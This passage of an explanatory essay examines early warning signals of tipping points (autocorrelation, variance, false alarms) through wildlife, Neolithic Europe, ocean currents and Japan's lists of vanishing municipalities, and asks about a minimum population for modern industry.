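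The table uses the same equation, with *r* at 0.1 a year, and assumes that random shocks add or remove about ten animals a year. The tipping point is a hunting rate of 20.25 per cent.

| Share killed each year | Steady population | Time to make up half of a small loss | Correlation between one year and the next | Typical distance from the steady population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0.8 years | 0.41 | 11 animals |
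| 10% | 435 | 1.2 years | 0.57 | 12 animals |
| 15% | 390 | 1.9 years | 0.70 | 14 animals |
| 19% | 331 | 4.7 years | 0.86 | 20 animals |
| 20% | 300 | 11.6 years | 0.94 | 30 animals |

The fourth column is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each year's deviation from normal resembles the previous year's. It rises because old shocks have not yet faded. The last column, the standard deviation, rises because new shocks add to the old ones. The variance, which is its square, grows about sevenfold from the first row to the last. In principle, an observer who knew nothing about hunting could see both increases in the yearly counts.

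Most of the increase comes late. At a hunting rate of 15 per cent, about three quarters of the way to the tipping point, the typical distance has grown only from 11 animals to 14. An observer would need nearly 300 years of counts at each hunting rate to tell a correlation of 0.57 from one of 0.70 with reasonable confidence. At 20 per cent the signal is strong, but the point of no return is then only 50 animals below the steady population, so a couple of bad years could wipe out the animals before hunting increases further.

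Infrastructure can slow down in the same way. In the earlier example of a network with 1,000 faults a year, a storm that leaves 300 unfinished repairs takes 25 crews about 1.2 years to clear, 22 crews three years, and 21 crews six years. A utility could measure this recovery time much more easily than a town could measure changes in the variance of its population. But that network has a limit at 20 crews and no tipping point, since hiring more crews always clears the backlog. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that warning signals can also come before mild, reversible changes. Slow recovery is therefore a good reason to hire another crew, but not evidence that a collapse is coming.

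The best evidence for the method comes from experiments. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added large predators to a lake over three years and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Field data are less clear. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in two bird populations, and notes that different signals often disagree within the same study.

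### Europe's first farmers

The best-known attempt to find warning signals in human populations concerns the Neolithic period, when farming spread through Europe. Populations grew quickly, but many fell within a few centuries. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) tested whether signals came before the falls, using data from more than 2,000 sites in nine regions. Some regions lost 60 per cent of their people within a century, according to the magazine Cosmos.

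Nobody counted these populations, so the researchers estimated them from radiocarbon dates. Seeds, bones and charcoal contain a form of carbon that decays at a known rate, which lets a laboratory estimate a range of likely ages for each sample. If more people leave more rubbish, a century with many dated remains probably had many people. The researchers combined the age ranges of all the samples in each region into a curve and used it as a measure of population. In seven of the nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse.

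In the region around Paris, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and then fell suddenly about 6,225 years ago. IFLScience reports that warning signs appeared there about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first came nearly 600 years before the fall and the second less than 100 years before it, so someone who knew about both still could not have predicted its date.

Radiocarbon counts have several weaknesses. The amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied, so the curve that converts measurements into calendar years has wiggles and flat stretches that can create false peaks. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* describes an apparent population peak around 9,500 years ago that coincides with a peak in the conversion curve and is probably not real. Each sample's likely ages may cover a century or more, so neighbouring years on the summed curve share many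 of the same samples, which raises the autocorrelation even if nothing unusual happened to the population. Older remains are more likely to have decayed, and many regions have too few dated samples to separate real changes from noise.

Downey and colleagues simulated these problems and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the signals. Other evidence suggests that at least some of the rises and falls were real. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that the radiocarbon curves match the share of young people in ancient cemeteries, and *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes similar booms and busts in the number of settlements. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if people abandoned their fields. However, this was more than 1,300 years after the fall that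 Downey's team studied.

The signals are less certain than the falls. A fall of 60 per cent can be visible despite a lot of noise, but autocorrelation and variance depend on small fluctuations, which the conversion to calendar years distorts most. Tree rings largely avoid this problem because they can date a roof beam to a single year. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* used tree-ring dates from the American Southwest and also found slower recovery before major upheavals.

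Neither study identifies a critical population size. Rising variance suggests that a society is becoming less stable, but doesn't show how many people it needs. The method also requires far more data than most towns have. Downey told the University of Maryland that nobody had tried it on humans before because it needs such long records. Japan has held about twenty national censuses since 1920, so a Japanese town has about twenty reliable counts.

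### Collapses that happen by chance

All nine Neolithic regions collapsed, and the researchers knew this when they looked for warning signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why this can mislead. The fallacy is named for trials like one in California in the 1960s, where a mathematician told the jury that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the criminal's description. The jury convicted a man who matched, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 1968. Among millions of people, an innocent person might well match, so the small chance of a match did not make the man's innocence equally unlikely.

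Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with an Allee threshold under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards a tipping point. Given enough time, though, chance fluctuations carried some populations below the threshold and they died out. The researchers examined the 500 observations before each of 266 such collapses. Variance and autocorrelation were much more likely to be rising in these observations than in the simulations as a whole, although the populations had not gradually lost stability.

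A population that dies out by chance moves a long way from its normal size in a short time. Several bad years in a row look like high autocorrelation, and a large excursion looks like high variance. A researcher who studies only famous collapses will therefore find "warnings" even where nobody could have foreseen the collapse. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found slowing down before eight ancient climate shifts, but these too had already happened.

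The ecologist John Drake replied that signals before a chance collapse might still be useful, since the collapse does happen. Boettiger and Hastings answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that any unusually large swing produces the same signals, whether the population then collapses or recovers. A manager who acted on them would often be reacting to a decline that was about to reverse.

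How much false alarms matter depends on how rare collapses are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 shrinking towns are close to a tipping point, and that a test detects 80 per cent of these but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 16 towns correctly and 98 wrongly, so about one alarm in seven is right. A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but miss more of the 20. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings propose drawing this trade-off as a curve before anyone relies on a signal. They found that detection could be unreliable even when the system behaved exactly as the theory assumed.

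An experiment such as the one with two lakes avoids the problem by including a lake that nobody disturbed. A more specific statistical model, built to detect the particular pattern of a system approaching a tipping point, also helps. Boettiger and Hastings tried one that gave no false alarms in the 266 chance collapses. Downey's team also looked for signals first and then checked whether a collapse followed, according to the Phys.org report on their study. That is a fairer test, but it still needs regions that stayed stable.

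### Thresholds in thousands of experiments

If thresholds were common, they should also appear in comparisons of many systems under different amounts of pressure. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that most studies of ecosystem tipping points rely on models because good data are scarce, and that a large analysis of real data rarely detected thresholds. That 2020 analysis combined 36 earlier reviews with about 4,600 measured responses of plants, animals and soils to pressures such as warming, fishing and fertiliser.

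Ecologists applied three tests to the 36 reviews. In 23 reviews, the response changed as the pressure increased. If different systems cross their thresholds at different pressures, responses should also become much more varied somewhere along the scale, but only three reviews showed this convincingly. None showed the two separate clusters of responses expected if ecosystems were switching between two states. For the most part, damage increased with pressure.

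This doesn't prove that thresholds are rare, because when the ecologists generated artificial data with a threshold built in, a modest amount of noise was enough to hide it. Other scientists replied in 2021 that averaging over many lakes can easily hide a threshold in one of them, and that there is plenty of evidence of thresholds from individual cases. They also argued that people don't need to know exactly where a threshold is. In an experiment with fishers in Colombia, just knowing that one existed made the fishers more careful.

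The reply is reasonable, but both sides agree that pooled data can't show where an individual lake will tip. Comparisons of towns likewise can't show the population at which an individual town's infrastructure will fail.

### Predicting a date

Some climate scientists have used warning signals to calculate when a system will tip. In 2023 two researchers predicted that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested that method and two others on 10,000 artificial records from a system that could not tip. The 2023 method gave a tipping date every time. Another gave one in about three quarters of cases, and the third, designed to cope with changing noise, in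 about half.

Researchers then applied the 2023 method to the real ocean, using sea temperatures as a substitute because nobody has measured the currents directly for long enough. The predicted date ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, depending on the choice of temperature index and data set. Much of the problem is that early measurements were sparse and each data set fills in the gaps differently, which changes the variance. Town records have similar gaps and breaks. Japan merged about 3,200 municipalities into about 1,700 between 1999 and 2010, so many of today's towns have no continuous records of their own.

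Ben-Yami and colleagues say the autocorrelation of these ocean records still shows a loss of stability after allowing for the uncertainties. They add that this doesn't establish that the currents will tip, or when.

Lohmann is more pessimistic. Warning signals develop only if a system has time to adjust as conditions change, and greenhouse gases are changing conditions faster than the deep ocean can follow. In his simulation of a simple system under fast change, the clearest warning came long after the point of no return. A society that loses half its electricians in two years may also change too fast to get a timely warning. He also describes a catch-22. Early warning signals are attractive because they require no detailed model, but without one, nobody can tell whether a signal means a complete collapse, a partial one or a minor reorganisation, and anyone who had such a model would have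 less need for the signals.

He still recommends using the signals, together with physical theory, realistic models and observations. Machine learning may eventually help too. According to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), it can find tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have barely tested it on real data.

### Tipping points in societies

Some critics doubt that the concept of a tipping point suits societies at all. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note that the term has been applied to mass migration, political polarisation, electric cars and food waste, and doubt that one concept can help much in understanding all of them. Researchers dispute even the original example, the idea that white residents abandoned American neighbourhoods once the share of Black residents passed a certain level.

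Kopp and colleagues also think that the word "point" implies more precision than exists. In some climate models, the Atlantic currents collapse in one run and survive in another with identical emissions, so no level of emissions separates the two outcomes. They argue that apparently sudden changes in society often result from many events over decades, and that it is a mistake to credit the last one. Predictions of collapse may also make it seem inevitable and discourage people from trying to prevent it. The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit similarly argued in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023) that researchers were overusing the label.

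Defenders of the term "tipping point" reply that it is useful shorthand. *Tipping into Confusion*, a short comment on the article by Kopp and colleagues, describes it as a name for complicated changes in which the feedbacks themselves change. The stricter definition by Abrams and colleagues, which requires feedback, a threshold and persistence, answers part of the criticism. By that definition, most losses in shrinking towns are not tipping points, because a town that loses its only bank usually keeps losing people at about the same rate as before.

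### Japan's lists of vanishing municipalities

In May 2014 the Japan Policy Council, a private group led by the former internal affairs minister Hiroya Masuda, named 896 of the 1,799 municipalities it examined as places that might disappear. In April 2024 a successor group, the Population Strategy Council, named 744 of 1,729. Both groups listed a municipality if its number of women aged 20 to 39 was projected to fall by at least half over 30 years, from 2010 to 2040 for the first list and from 2020 to 2050 for the second.

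The rule focuses on these women because they have nearly all the children, and after about 30 years their daughters take their place. Replacing a generation takes about 2.07 children per woman, so at 1.4 children, 100 women have about 68 daughters who reach the same age. If a quarter of those daughters move away, about 51 remain, and the town is close to being listed. If the same share kept leaving, the town would need about 2.8 children per woman to keep 100 women, which is roughly Israel's rate but far above Japan's. At 1.0 children per woman, the town would be listed even if nobody left.

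The council's warning that such towns will keep shrinking is sound, but the choice of a half is arbitrary, since a fall of 49 per cent has almost the same effects as a fall of 51 per cent. Services depend more on how many people are left. At 1.2 children per woman, a town with 800 women in this age group has about 48 births a year. If the number of women halves, it still has 24, enough for a school that needs about eight pupils in each year to teach the years separately. A village with 200 such women that loses only 40 per cent of them drops from 12 births to about seven. It will probably have to combine classes, but it isn't on the list. The 2014 report partly accounted for this by picking out 523 listed places that would have fewer than 10,000 people in 2040, though that cutoff is also arbitrary.

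The length of the list also depends heavily on assumptions about migration. Japan's official projection in 2013 assumed that movement between regions would slow, and only 373 municipalities met the rule. The council assumed that people would keep leaving at the recent rate, which raised the number to 896.

The council attributed the fall to 744 in 2024 mainly to foreign residents, since the newer official projection assumed that about 164,000 more foreigners would arrive each year than leave, compared with 69,000 in the earlier one. The fall was not a sign that more women were having children. In all, 239 municipalities came off the list and 99 joined it. Another 33 on the new list were in Fukushima, which the 2014 list had left out because of the nuclear accident. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because the earlier list counted the wards of several big cities separately.

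All of the listed places still existed in 2024. Japan had 1,718 cities, towns and villages in the summer of 2014, not counting Tokyo's wards, and the same 1,718 ten years later. This is only a weak test of the forecast, because the forecast runs to 2040 and a municipality can lose many of its services while its town hall stays open. In a 2006 government survey, municipalities named a little over 400 hamlets as likely to disappear within ten years. When the government checked about four years later, fewer than one in ten of these had gone. People who knew the hamlets well had underestimated how long a few elderly residents would stay.

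Local government may also need a minimum population. In 2017 Okawa, a village of about 400 people on the island of Shikoku, considered replacing its elected assembly with a meeting of all voters because it had too few candidates. It kept the assembly by clarifying which outside jobs members could hold. This change lowered the number of residents needed to sustain an assembly, and in 2019 seven people stood for six seats.

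The lists had a large effect on policy, whether or not they were good forecasts. Within months of the first one, the government created a minister for regional revitalisation, and parliament passed a law asking every prefecture and municipality to write a population strategy. The state then offered grants of about 100 billion yen a year, which it doubled in the 2025 budget. The first list unexpectedly included the Tokyo ward of Toshima, which had nearly 300,000 people. Toshima expanded its nurseries and was no longer on the list in 2024.

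These reactions make the forecast harder to judge. If a listed town survives, the forecast may have been wrong, or the town may have survived because of what it did in response. But the council said in 2024 that many municipalities had mostly competed for the same young people, so a town that gained residents often took them from its neighbour. Tokumi Odagiri, a professor at Meiji University who studies rural policy, objected in 2014 that the list could make residents and officials give up on places that might have lasted, and might encourage the state to withdraw from them. Kopp and colleagues see the same danger in predictions of social tipping points.

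### A threshold for the whole world

*Just Before Collapse* (Kloor 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues, who wrote in 2009 that people may discover where thresholds lie in systems that tip repeatedly, such as lakes and fields. Engineers know which frequencies damage turbines because they have built and tested many turbines. Estimates of the population a Japanese town needs to keep a dentist are rough, but they draw on data from more than 1,700 municipalities.

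Forecasters have no past cases on which to check their methods, because there is only one world economy and it has never shrunk below the size needed to keep modern industry going. Lohmann calls climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem because it has the same limitation. This is one reason Stross and others could reach such different estimates without anyone being able to show which was wrong.

Countries that have lost most of their trade provide the closest available evidence. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba's imports fell by about three quarters in four years. Its 11 million people had long power cuts, and farmers replaced tractors with oxen, but the grid and the hospitals kept working. Cuba could still buy some oil, medicines and spare parts, though. No modern country has had to make everything for itself, so these cases show how a society copes when it is connected to fewer people,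 but not the minimum population needed to sustain its infrastructure.

A world minimum would also change over time. Better farm machinery reduces the number of people needed to grow food, while each new generation of computer chips depends on more specialists and more expensive factories. The minimum depends on trade too, because a billion people who trade freely can specialise more than a billion divided into hostile blocs.

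Even a slow change in the minimum population would greatly change the date at which a shrinking population reaches it. Suppose that the world has one billion people, its population halves every century, and modern industry needs 100 million. If the minimum stayed fixed, the population would reach it after about 330 years. If new technology raised the minimum by half a per cent a year, the population would reach it after about 190 years, and if technology lowered it by half a per cent a year, after about 1,200. Nobody can yet measure whether the minimum is rising or falling.
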